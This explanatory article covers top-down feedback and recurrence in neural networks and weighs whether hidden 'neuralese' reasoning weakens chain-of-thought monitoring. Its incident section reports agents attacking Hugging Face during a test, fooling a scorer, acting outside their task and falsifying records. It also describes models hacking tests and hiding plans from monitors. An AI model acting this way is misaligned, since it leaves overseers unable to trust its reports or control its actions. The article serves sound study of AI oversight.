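# Does top-down feedback in neural networks change their interpretability and controllability?

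## What top-down feedback is and which networks have it

Top-down feedback in a neural network is a connection that carries information from a later stage back to an earlier one. Brains have many such connections. Most artificial networks lack them, including most large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which compute in one direction from input to output. The route that information takes through a system affects how well people can understand, predict and correct it, and researchers disagree on whether feedback would help or hurt. The question became practical for language models in 2026, when new training methods made feedback easier to add. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) added it to a finished model of 4.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with 2,752 new ones. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built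 a related looping technique into part of its model GPT-6 Astra, and that this had alarmed safety experts.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

A neural network transforms a list of numbers in stages, its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, which make up most of the network's parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list on. The lists between input and output are the hidden states, and one complete run from input to output is a forward pass. If hₙ stands for the hidden state after layer n, and h₀ for the input, a feedforward network fits into one line:

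> hₙ = fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

Every layer runs once, with weights of its own, and nothing comes back.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass up through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention step and a small feedforward network. Each block adds its output to the state it received. Attention is the step in which positions in the text exchange information. It scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current token, then mixes in stored information from those positions in proportion to the scores. At the top of the stack, an output matrix turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples one.

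Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, as Cai and colleagues explain. The final state of one token therefore never reaches the early layers of the next. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director. If the network identifies the director only in its upper layers, too few layers may remain to look up the birthplace, and the lower layers at the next position can't access the name. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment on such two-step questions in which Biran and colleagues fixed up to 66% of the failures by manually inserting the late state into an earlier layer.

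### The loop that language models already have

A single forward pass of a language model is feedforward, but the term fits the generation of a whole answer less well, because the token sampled after each pass returns to the bottom layer as the next input. Tirosh and colleagues describe two channels between one token and the next: attention, which carries information to higher layers, and the written token, which is the only channel that carries information from higher layers back to lower ones.

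A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17, back down to the bottom of the network. The hidden state of the language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) consists of 5,280 numbers, or roughly 84,000 bits at 16 bits each. This is an upper limit, and the useful information may be far smaller, but the gap is large enough to explain why engineers want a second channel.

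A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before it answers, and it uses the token loop. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes it as a scratchpad. One forward pass can do only a limited amount of work on a problem, so the model writes down an intermediate result, which becomes input for further passes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives an example in a September 2026 article: asked for two numbers with the sum 10 and the product 21, a model first writes 5 and 5, gets the product 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. The model runs through all its layers again for each new step, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

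Everything that takes this path has to become text, which people can read, and much of the later argument about oversight builds on this. But the text is an incomplete record, because hidden states from earlier positions also stay in the model's memory. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls these states "depth-frozen". Higher layers can use them at later positions without their content appearing in the text, but the states cannot return to the bottom layer to be processed again.

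### Networks that return hidden states

The oldest alternative is the recurrent network over time. It takes in one element of a sequence at a time and combines it with its own previous state:

> hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at step t. Speech recognition and machine translation relied on such networks before transformers. The network has to fit everything it retains from the past into hₜ, which it overwrites at every step.

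Predictive coding comes from neuroscience, where researchers proposed it in the 1990s as an account of the visual cortex. In this theory, descending connections carry predictions of the lower area's activity, and ascending connections carry the errors, the part of that activity the predictions missed. The theory offers an explanation for cells that respond to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. Natural scenes are full of long edges, so a higher area that covers more of the image can predict the middle of a long line from its surroundings, leaving little error for the cell to signal. A short isolated line is harder to predict, so the error is large.

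With one number per layer, the update looks like this:

> r ← r + k·U·(x − U·r)

Suppose the lower layer has activity x = 10, the higher layer has state r, which starts at 3, and the connection between them has weight U = 2. The constant k = 0.1 sets the size of each correction.

- **Prediction:** the higher layer sends down 2 × 3 = 6.
- **Error:** the lower layer's activity exceeds this by 10 − 6 = 4.
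- **Correction:** the higher state becomes 3 + 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 3.8.

The next prediction is 7.6, the error is 2.4 and the corrected state is 4.28. Each round multiplies the error by 0.6, so r approaches 5. At that value the prediction matches the activity and the update leaves r unchanged, which makes 5 a fixed point.

Suppose we add a third layer above, which predicts that r should be 4. If both errors count equally, r settles at 4.8. The prediction sent to the bottom is then 9.6, which leaves an error of 0.4. The top layer's prediction has pulled the middle layer away from the value that the input alone supports. To explain a layer's state in such a network, an analyst therefore has to look at the layers above it as well as those below, whereas in a feedforward network the layers below are enough.

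In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added top-down feedback to two full-sized, standard image classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. At every step, each layer's new state is the sum of four terms: input from the layer below (with a weight of 0.8 in their default setting), the prediction from the layer above (0.1), the layer's own previous state (0.1), and a small correction that reduces the error of its prediction for the layer below. They froze the original forward weights and trained only the feedback weights, solely to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. The network therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original classifier before the first correction, so any later change in its answers comes from the feedback.

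A looped transformer goes in another direction. It applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The version by Geiping and colleagues has two ordinary layers that turn the text into an internal representation e, four layers that loop, and two more that produce the output. The loop is

> sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R stands for the four shared layers and s₀ is random noise. Eight layers with 32 loops make an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The representation e enters afresh on every round, since otherwise the final state would depend only on where the loop began. During training the number of loops varies at random, so that whoever runs the model can choose it later. Commercial and open models use fewer. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each token through 22 blocks twice, and ByteDance's Ouro, which sends it through 48 blocks four times. Looping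 saves storage for weights. It saves no computation, because 44 block applications cost about the same whether or not their weights repeat.

Latent reasoning replaces the chain of thought, or part of it, with hidden states. In the simplified notation of *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026):

> hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁)

The best-known system is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built on the small model GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In language mode, it generates text as usual. In latent mode, it samples no token and instead feeds the top hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token embedding. Training starts from ordinary written solutions and gradually replaces the written steps with hidden states, beginning with the first step. These states are trained only to help predict the remaining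 text, so they need not encode the sentences they replaced, or any sentence at all. Hao and colleagues found that one state could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain follows only one.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) sorts these methods by where the extra computation happens. Written and latent chains add positions to the sequence, so the context grows as the reasoning gets longer. Looped layers add computation at existing positions, so the context stays the same length.

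Latent feedback keeps the written token and adds the hidden state to it:

> hₜ = f(eₜ combined with hₜ₋₁)

The embedding of the latest token is eₜ, and hₜ₋₁ is the top hidden state from the previous step. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, combine them in the simplest way: they rescale hₜ₋₁, multiply it by a learned matrix and add the result to eₜ. Wang and colleagues use a gate, in which the token controls how much of each component of the hidden state passes through. Tirosh and colleagues feed back the model's probabilities for its 1,024 likeliest next tokens, which keeps information about the alternatives as well as the chosen token. All of these models still write ordinary text and can still write a chain of thought, but the text no longer contains all the information fed back to the bottom of the network.

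Transformers normally train on all positions of a passage in parallel, because the passage supplies the correct token at each one. With latent feedback, the bottom layer at each position has to wait for the top layer at the previous position, which would force training to proceed token by token. Processing the passage more than once avoids this. In the first pass, every position runs without feedback. In the second, every position runs again and receives the top state that the previous position had in the first pass. Further passes bring the states closer to those of true token-by-token generation, and according to Huang and colleagues two or three passes are usually close enough. In their training, 15% of updates use a single pass and the rest use two, which takes about 1.2 times the usual compute per token.

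In return, at a fixed model size, their models matched the accuracy of an ordinary transformer with up to 48% less computation or up to 47% less unique text. The models were small, with at most 778 million parameters. When model size could vary, a slightly larger ordinary transformer did a little better on the same training budget, but it costs more to run. The design would therefore appeal to developers who want a model that is cheaper to run or who have little training text.

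### Local recurrence, looping and descending connections

These designs feed different information back to different places, and some hardly count as top-down, but public discussion tends to call them all "recurrence" or "latent reasoning".

Local recurrence is a connection from a layer to itself. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) separates these lateral connections from feedback connections, which run from a higher area to a lower one. *Latent Lattice Language Models* (Duggal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with lateral connections, in which each layer keeps its own state from token to token without sending anything from it to the layers below.

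A looped transformer sends late states back to early layers. When the last shared layer finishes a round, the first shared layer starts again from its result. There are no dedicated feedback connections; the same forward weights run again on the same token. This feedback ends when the token is finished. In Nanbeige, each round keeps its own attention memory, so the first round on a new token attends to what the first round produced on earlier tokens, and the second round attends to what the second round produced. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* contrasts this with a classic recurrent network, in which a hidden state builds up without limit over the whole answer.

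Descending connections in the full sense have their own weights, and in the brain they also seem to act differently from ascending ones. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* describes a network with four visual and three auditory areas in which ascending input drives a neuron, while descending input only multiplies existing activity, so it can amplify a response but not create one. The experimenters kept the same areas connected and changed only which connections counted as ascending. A version modelled on human anatomy, with feedback running from auditory to visual areas, tended to favour the image when an ambiguous picture came with a conflicting sound. The other versions had to learn to do so. The reviewers at the journal eLife judged the evidence solid for this effect but only partial for a general framework that predicts behaviour. The result suggests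 that the direction of a connection matters, not just whether a loop exists.

| Design | What goes back | Where it re-enters | Weights for the return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | One written token | Bottom of the stack, next token | The embedding table |
| Local recurrence | A layer's own state | The same layer, next token | Yes, within the layer |
| Looped transformer | The state at the end of the looped block | The start of that block, same token | None, or an adapter at the entrance |
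| Latent reasoning (Coconut) | The top hidden state, without a token | Bottom of the stack, next position | None |
| Latent feedback | A hidden state or output probabilities, with the token | Usually the bottom of the stack, next token | A matrix, a gate or a set of scaling factors |
| Predictive coding | A prediction of the lower layer's activity | Each layer from the one above, same input | A full set for each pair of layers |

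Some networks fall between rows. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) combines latent reasoning with latent feedback by inserting latent reasoning positions after every token and passing the last of these states to the next token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives lower parts of the stack access to the outputs of individual higher parts at the previous token, which is closer to the many separate descending routes in the cortex.

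The term "top-down" can be only loosely accurate for a trained network. The design by Cai and colleagues runs a second stream of information alongside the usual one, and training determines how strongly each layer writes to and reads from the second stream. After training, the middle layers did most of the writing and reading, and the top third of the network hardly wrote to the stream, so the information fed back came mostly from the middle layers.

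### Unrolling a loop into layers

Any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be converted into a feedforward network, a process van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call unrolling. Unrolling fixes the number of steps in advance, makes a copy of the network for each step, and turns every backward connection into a forward connection to the next copy. The resulting network is deeper than the original, and many of its layers have identical weights. A sceptic may therefore object that the distinction between feedforward and recurrent networks is only a matter of how they are drawn.

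The equivalence is literal in the predictive-coding example above. With those weights, one round of prediction, error and correction computes r ← 0.6r + 0.2x. Three rounds are the same as three successive layers that each apply this formula. Starting from r = 3, both versions give 4.568, so an observer couldn't tell from the output which one produced it.

The equivalence matters to the argument over language models because it means that a deep enough ordinary model could do anything that a model with a fixed number of loops can do in a single pass. Conversion can also go the other way, from feedforward to recurrent. Liao and Poggio, whose work van Bergen and Kriegeskorte discuss, took a popular family of very deep feedforward vision networks and forced their layers to share weights, which turned them into unrolled recurrent networks with about the same accuracy.

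However, it leaves out three things. One is variable run time. Three copies of the formula stop at 4.568, while the loop can continue until it is as close to 5 as needed. Spoerer and colleagues tested a vision network that stopped as soon as its confidence passed a threshold, so it took longer on hard images than on easy ones. By changing the threshold, they could match the accuracy of several feedforward networks with about the same average amount of computation. A network that carries its state through an endless stream of input has no finite unrolled copy.

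Reusing the same layers also keeps a network smaller. The looping layers of the model by Geiping and colleagues hold about 1.5 billion parameters, while a network with separate weights for each of 32 rounds would need 48 billion for the same part. The skull limits the size of a brain, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that many feasible recurrent networks would become unworkably large when unrolled.

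Finally, even if a feedforward network could reproduce the loop, training doesn't push it to do so. In the example, a single layer with free weights could learn r = 0.5x and reach 5 in one step, without gradual correction. Shared weights push training towards procedures that improve an estimate by repetition, so someone inspecting the two networks will find different mechanisms.

Training on a short unrolled version can produce a network that performs poorly when the feedback runs for more passes. Cai and colleagues compared eight ways of training their feedback model. The model trained with two passes scored best when tested with two passes and worst when tested with eight. In generation, which corresponds to very many passes, it was no more accurate than a model without feedback. A safety test on the unrolled version could be misleading for the same reason, since it would examine a different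 computation from the one in use.

### Three yardsticks

"Harder to understand and control" covers several properties, and a network may do well on one and badly on another.

The tractability of mechanistic interpretability is how easily researchers can explain a network's behaviour by the computations of its parts. Two common tools are activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see what that state causes, and vocabulary projection (the logit lens), which decodes a hidden state directly with the output matrix to see which words it would yield. Both tools can still be used on a network with loops. Hao and colleagues note that Coconut's hidden states can be decoded this way, although the model never does so. However, a loop makes the results harder to interpret, because the same layer acts several times on different states and a change at one step affects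 that layer's later inputs.

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make the network err. Researchers usually measure it as the network's accuracy under attack for a given size of alteration. Resistance to accidental damage, such as blur or sensor noise, is a different property, and a network can gain one without the other. A fair test requires an attacker who knows about the feedback and can work around it.

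Predictability is how well people can forecast a system's behaviour in conditions they have not tried, including longer runs and more loops than in training. Steerability is how reliably they can redirect, correct or stop it. For language models, people can use the chain of thought for both. Its value depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the model exposes. Researchers also measure how well a model can shape its own chain of thought on request, which they call chain-of-thought controllability. Despite the similar name, a high score on this measure is bad for people's control over the model, because a model that can shape its chain of thought can also leave things out of it.

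## The case that feedback makes AI systems harder to oversee

Most objections to feedback in language models concern the chain of thought. Critics fear that feedback would replace much of this readable text with hidden reasoning, which they call "neuralese". Their argument has four premises:

1. In a standard transformer, long reasoning has to pass through written text, so overseers can read it. Feedback removes that necessity.
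2. Reasoning that never becomes text may drift towards concepts that people lack.
3. A small amount of recurrence creates competitive pressure for more.
4. When AI systems cause harm, investigators rely on written reasoning to find out what happened and why.

A separate argument concerns mechanism. Loops let each part of a network influence every other part, which makes causes harder to trace.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

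The argument about text comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It starts from working memory, where a model keeps intermediate results it needs later. As described earlier, only written tokens can bring them back down to the lower layers.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens. Its longest chain of computation could have 100,000 steps, but it must pass through the text at least every 100 steps. If the model runs all its layers four times per token, as a looped transformer might, that limit rises to 400. Latent feedback removes the limit by sending the top layer's state directly back to the bottom layer, so all 100,000 steps could run without passing through the text.

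Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand it. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on training. Models learn from human text, so they tend to use words as people do, though a model could in principle use words to mean something else.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Training typically rewards the final result and doesn't directly grade the working, so the working can contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their working. An automated monitor can read the working and flag such passages.

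Korbak and colleagues say a model might reveal its plans either because it needs to write out its reasoning to complete the task or because it tends to do so anyway. Feedback removes the need but not necessarily the tendency, and they consider it unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each. If most of it comes from the tendency, a little feedback might not make monitoring much less effective. But monitoring would then already be weak protection, since a model that knows about the monitor could stop writing out its reasoning.

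The premise also depends on dangerous acts requiring long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for acts that require planning and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers, but they call it an open question. Even then, the architecture guarantees only that overseers get some text, and the model may need text only for the harmless-looking parts of the work. An agent that intends to steal a file could write down the file's size and the transfer speed without writing down why it needs them.

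### Whether hidden reasoning would become alien

The word "neuralese" became widely used largely because of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. The model then feeds its hidden states back to its early layers and stores its long-term memory as lists of numbers instead of notes. To learn what it is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a translation or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

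Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, treats the choice between neuralese and English as pivotal in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the bad ending, the AIs think and communicate in neuralese, so nobody can check whether they are plotting. In the ending that humanity survives, companies accept weaker performance to keep the AIs thinking in English, and have older models that are too limited to plot read what the new ones write. A story can't show that neuralese would have these effects, and *AI 2027* allows that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the outlook more hopeful.

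Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he expected AIs able to reason privately for an unlimited time would probably learn concepts that people fundamentally don't understand. Groups of agents might also start to communicate in hidden states because it is more efficient, and a company would then lose a great deal by switching back to natural language. A drift towards unreadable reasoning is plausible because training favours whatever hidden states produce good results, whether or not anyone can read them.

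However, text can drift too. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models moved away from legible English when training rewarded only outcomes, and they warn that more training of this kind could do the same to the chain of thought. The premise therefore depends on hidden states drifting further or faster than text. One reason to expect this is that written reasoning starts out as human language.

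Mallen's premise also depends on translation failing. Translation tools already exist. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, introduced one that turns a model's hidden states into text. Alexander also leaves open the possibility that weak, trustworthy models might learn to interpret neuralese, which would allow monitoring to resume. But a tool that works on today's hidden states may not work on those of the future models Mallen describes, because concepts with no English equivalent are hard to translate. Mallen's claim is a forecast about models that reason privately at great length, and according to *What is neuralese?*, an essay from September 2026, no publicly available model was known to do so.

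### Whether a little recurrence leads to more

Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI had used a looped transformer in Astra made competition central to the debate. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far, but he inferred from the reports that the recurrence was limited and that Astra still relied on written reasoning. His biggest concern was that OpenAI would naturally go on to scale up the recurrence until nearly all the model's reasoning was hidden. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, pointed out that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, noted that rivals might go further even if OpenAI did not.

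Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, first called the news very bad if true. He had expected misaligned AIs to leave plenty of evidence in their chains of thought, which would help companies and governments respond sensibly. Without that evidence, investigators would have to rely on the AI's actions and its own account of its thinking. Hashim then reported a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of the 2023 model GPT-4's. Larsen called this great news, writing that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed and seemed to add only a little depth of unwritten computation. But he still thought it very important that companies go no further until they have much better tools for alignment and interpretability.

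Larsen's objection was thus to the amount of hidden computation, and loops as such mattered less. For a model with few loops, most of the case then rests on the prediction that the number will grow. (Greenblatt remained worried about Astra itself, because it seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", as he put it in a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).)

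There are commercial reasons to expect feedback to become more common. It can make a model of a given size perform better. It can also let a model reason without writing the reasoning down, which would make that reasoning harder for competitors to copy by training on the model's output (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*).

Small steps are also hard to resist one at a time. *What is neuralese?* describes a fear among safety researchers that each step will look reasonable and technically keep to a company's commitments, until together the steps have removed every important safeguard. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for this reason that flat prohibitions work better than numerical limits, and much better than vague ones. It compares them to the ban on doping in sport, which an athlete breaks even by doping only in training.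 But a flat rule would treat two loops the same as two thousand, and Larsen's reaction suggests that the difference matters a great deal.

The evidence that adding more feedback will remain worthwhile is mixed. *AI 2027* guessed in 2025 that leading companies had not adopted neuralese because the performance gain was too small to justify slower training. Training in repeated passes avoids most of that slowdown, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on small models. The open looped transformers described earlier use far fewer loops than the research model by Geiping and colleagues. The eight-pass test by Cai and colleagues also showed that a company can't necessarily increase the feedback in a finished model.

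Companies also have reasons not to adopt neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the business value of readable reasoning and the delay that extra depth adds to each token. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expected monitoring to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, which would make an unmonitorable model less useful to them. He also warned that the race could start because people wrongly believed OpenAI had already adopted neuralese. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, so he evidently didn't think the race was inevitable.

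### What investigators learned from written reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

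The chains of thought helped answer questions about motive that a record of actions would have left open. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and less in stealing the answers. The transcripts also showed that agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assigned task. Greenblatt wrote in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* that the investigation would have been "greatly undermined" without the chains of thought. Mallen doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did without them.

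Records of actions are a poor substitute if agents can falsify them. METR found that agents had made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Greenblatt argued that agents capable of extensive hidden reasoning could have built an elaborate false account without revealing the plan in their text.

But the investigation was still difficult, even with readable text. Greenblatt reported that the team had to rely heavily on AI tools because there was so much material, and that the tools' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators learned of several central parts of the story only during their last visit. The mitigating factors he listed, which may not apply in future, included natural-language reasoning and the lack of any strong reason to suspect the AI tools of sabotaging the work. The incident supports the claim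 that investigators need written reasoning, but it also shows that they can still struggle when they have all of it.

The messages between agents were another source of text, and feedback inside each agent would not have removed them. Removing them would take a second change, in which agents exchange hidden states directly. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) treats such communication as a separate risk and notes that some forms of it would add little depth to the computation. Models with few loops could therefore still communicate with each other in ways that nobody can read.

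The investigation also took place after the damage was done. Readable reasoning prevents harm only if a person or an automated monitor reads it in time, and Hashim reports a common view that better monitoring of the chains of thought would have let OpenAI intervene much sooner.

### Tracing causes through a loop

The argument from mechanism is that feedback makes cause and effect inside a network harder to trace, which would apply even if nobody used the chain of thought for oversight. In a single pass through an ordinary network, each layer can affect only the layers after it. If a researcher replaces the hidden state at layer 20, layers 1 to 19 have already run, so any change in the output must have come through the later layers. In a loop, the altered state reaches layers 1 to 19 on the next round. The researcher then has to work out in which round a layer mattered, and whether it affected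 the output directly or through layers it had changed earlier.

In a four-layer network without loops, there are six pairs of layers in which one can influence the other. If the four layers form a loop, each can influence all four, including itself, which makes 16 possible influences. Unrolling eight rounds of the loop gives a chain of 32 steps, with 496 pairs of an earlier and a later step.

An ordinary network with 32 layers also has 496 such pairs. Unrolling the loop restores the one-way order, so for a fixed number of rounds the difficulty comes from the depth of the computation, not from the loop. The looped network may even be simpler to study, since it has only four sets of weights.

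Latent feedback makes these methods harder to apply, because the unrolled computation grows with every token. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether a chain of thought matters to the final answer by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Latent feedback makes this test less reliable, because hidden states can carry the original conclusion back to the bottom of the network even after a researcher has changed the sentence that expressed it. Attention to earlier hidden states already makes the result somewhat less clear in ordinary models.

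### What the case depends on

Whether feedback really makes oversight harder turns on five empirical claims:

- Serious misbehaviour requires more reasoning than a model can do without writing, and realistic amounts of feedback would bring it within reach. If an ordinary model can already plan such acts in a single pass, feedback adds less to the danger.
- Models with feedback actually leave more of the relevant reasoning out of their text, compared with equally capable models without it.
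- Hidden reasoning becomes unreadable faster than translation tools improve.
- More feedback continues to improve the largest models, by enough to outweigh the added delay and the loss of readable reasoning.
- Loops are harder to analyse than ordinary networks that perform the same number of steps.

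## The case that brain-like feedback makes AI systems easier to oversee

The case for brain-like feedback comes mostly from neuroscience and computer vision. Its supporters usually mean descending connections that carry expectations, as in predictive coding, rather than the hidden states that return to the bottom of a language model, which worry critics of neuralese. They argue that descending connections help a network correct misleading input, making its errors more like human ones. Prediction errors could also serve as an alarm, a network that settles into a stable state might be easier to describe, and neuroscientists already have tools for studying feedback loops.

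*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest account of this outlook. The roadmap examines which features of the brain could make AI safer, and covers robustness, interpretability and the design of whole cognitive systems. Feedback plays only a small part in it, so much of its support for this case is indirect.

### How feedback helps primates see

The best evidence that feedback improves perception comes from monkeys. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits…*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) used 1,320 images, each showing one of ten kinds of object. Many of the objects had cluttered backgrounds or parts missing. Two monkeys and 88 people saw images for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects had been there. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network, and picked out 266 "challenge" images, which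 the primates recognised far better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" images, which were easy for both.

If the challenge images depend on feedback, the brain should take longer to identify the objects in them. Kar and colleagues recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that identifies objects. They measured how well a simple classifier could name the object from each 10 milliseconds of activity. The classifier matched the monkeys' own accuracy after a median of 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The neurons started responding equally early to both, so the delay arose after the signal had reached them. AlexNet's activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in the early responses, but less than 20% in the late ones.

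In a further test, a scrambled picture immediately followed the image. Researchers think this disrupts feedback but spares the first feedforward response. When the image was shown only briefly, the scrambled picture hurt recognition of the challenge images more than recognition of the other images. When the monkeys saw the image for 267 milliseconds, this difference disappeared.

These results left open whether the brain's advantage requires loops and which circuit is responsible. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers solved some of the challenge images and predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did, so the advantage may come from extra processing steps, which a network can get from depth as well as from loops. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), Kar and DiCarlo tested one candidate circuit by using a drug to silence parts of the prefrontal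 cortex, which lies beyond the inferior temporal cortex. The late responses deteriorated, the monkeys did worse on the images that take longest to solve, and their behaviour became more like that of feedforward models. In *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout* (2026), Wehrheim and Kar recorded from both areas at once. Prefrontal activity accounted for about 10% of the variation in inferior temporal responses, and for markedly more when the image was hard.

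There is therefore good evidence, including causal evidence from the drug experiment, that feedback helps primates recognise hard images. It doesn't follow that feedback will do the same for a machine.

### Whether machines would inherit human errors

Feedforward networks can fail in ways people find hard to predict. Kar and colleagues saw no obvious property that separated the challenge images from the controls. Kar told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2019 that models handled many cluttered or partly covered objects, and that people's guesses about why models failed had held the research back. If feedback made a network fail where people fail, its overseers could use their own experience to predict its mistakes.

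In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested this idea and found little support for it. They compared 15 networks, some with top-down connections, with more than 200 people. The images showed eight kinds of object, altered in 16 ways that earlier research had linked to feedback, such as covering 80% of the object or scrambling part of the image. Larger networks performed better and agreed more with people about which alterations were difficult, whether or not they were recurrent. Among recurrent networks, but not feedforward ones, larger networks matched people's pattern of confusions (which objects a viewer mistakes for which others) less well than smaller ones.

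For existing networks, the claim that feedback makes errors more human is conjecture, and the broadest of these comparisons is evidence against it. A proponent could reply that the loops in these networks are crude and that better ones might make errors more human. Maniquet and colleagues doubt that such networks reproduce the many things feedback does in the brain, and they cite earlier work in which recurrent networks predicted human reaction times better than feedforward networks of the same size.

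Mineault and colleagues propose a more direct approach: training networks to imitate the brain's internal activity as well as its answers. They cite several experiments in which this made image classifiers more robust. In their simulation, a robust artificial network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. With little training data, a student network that learned only the teacher's answers was right 45% of the time under attack, while one that also imitated its internal activity was right 62% of the time. Adversarial training, which includes manipulated examples in the training data, reached 68%, and adding imitation to it gained at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training remains the most successful defence and that no theory yet explains why imitation helps. The method also copies what the brain computes but not its feedback loops, so the results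 provide little evidence about feedback. Experiments that add feedback itself to image classifiers have had mixed results.

Human-like errors can also be dangerous. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. A supervisor who makes the same mistakes as the system may also fail to notice them. If a driver and a car's camera system both overlook pedestrians in fog, the driver is a poor backup. The roadmap proposes copying selected strengths, such as robust perception and cooperation, and leaving out the flaws. Proponents could add that familiar errors are easier to plan for, because we already design street lighting and speed limits around the known limits of human eyesight. Selective copying works for perception but is less convincing for motives, where copying a strength without the accompanying flaws requires knowing how the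 brain produces each.

### Prediction errors as an alarm

Predictive feedback can let people see what input a network predicts. *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) fixes the top layer to a label, such as a particular digit, and lets the lower layers adjust until they produce a matching image. An analyst can then inspect that image to see how the network represents the digit. When the network is given a real image, the difference between that image and the network's prediction measures how badly its interpretation fits.

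*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) detects manipulated images by measuring how much each image differs from a reconstruction of it. A classifier first names the object, then a second network redraws the image from the classifier's top-level description of that object. If someone has altered a 6 so that the classifier takes it for a 1, the redrawn image looks like a 1 and differs greatly from the original, so the method flags it. With a threshold that would flag 5% of ordinary images, the method caught many attacks on three sets of small images showing handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers.

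They then designed an attack that also keeps the redrawn image close to the original. It could evade detection, but it changed the classifier's answer less often, and many of the resulting images looked like the wrong class to people too. This is a partial success for the defense, because an attacker who has to make a 6 look like a 1 can no longer keep the change invisible. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) develops the method further and expresses a similar hope that networks could come to rely on the image properties that people use.

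So the alarm works in small demonstrations, but it faces several obstacles:

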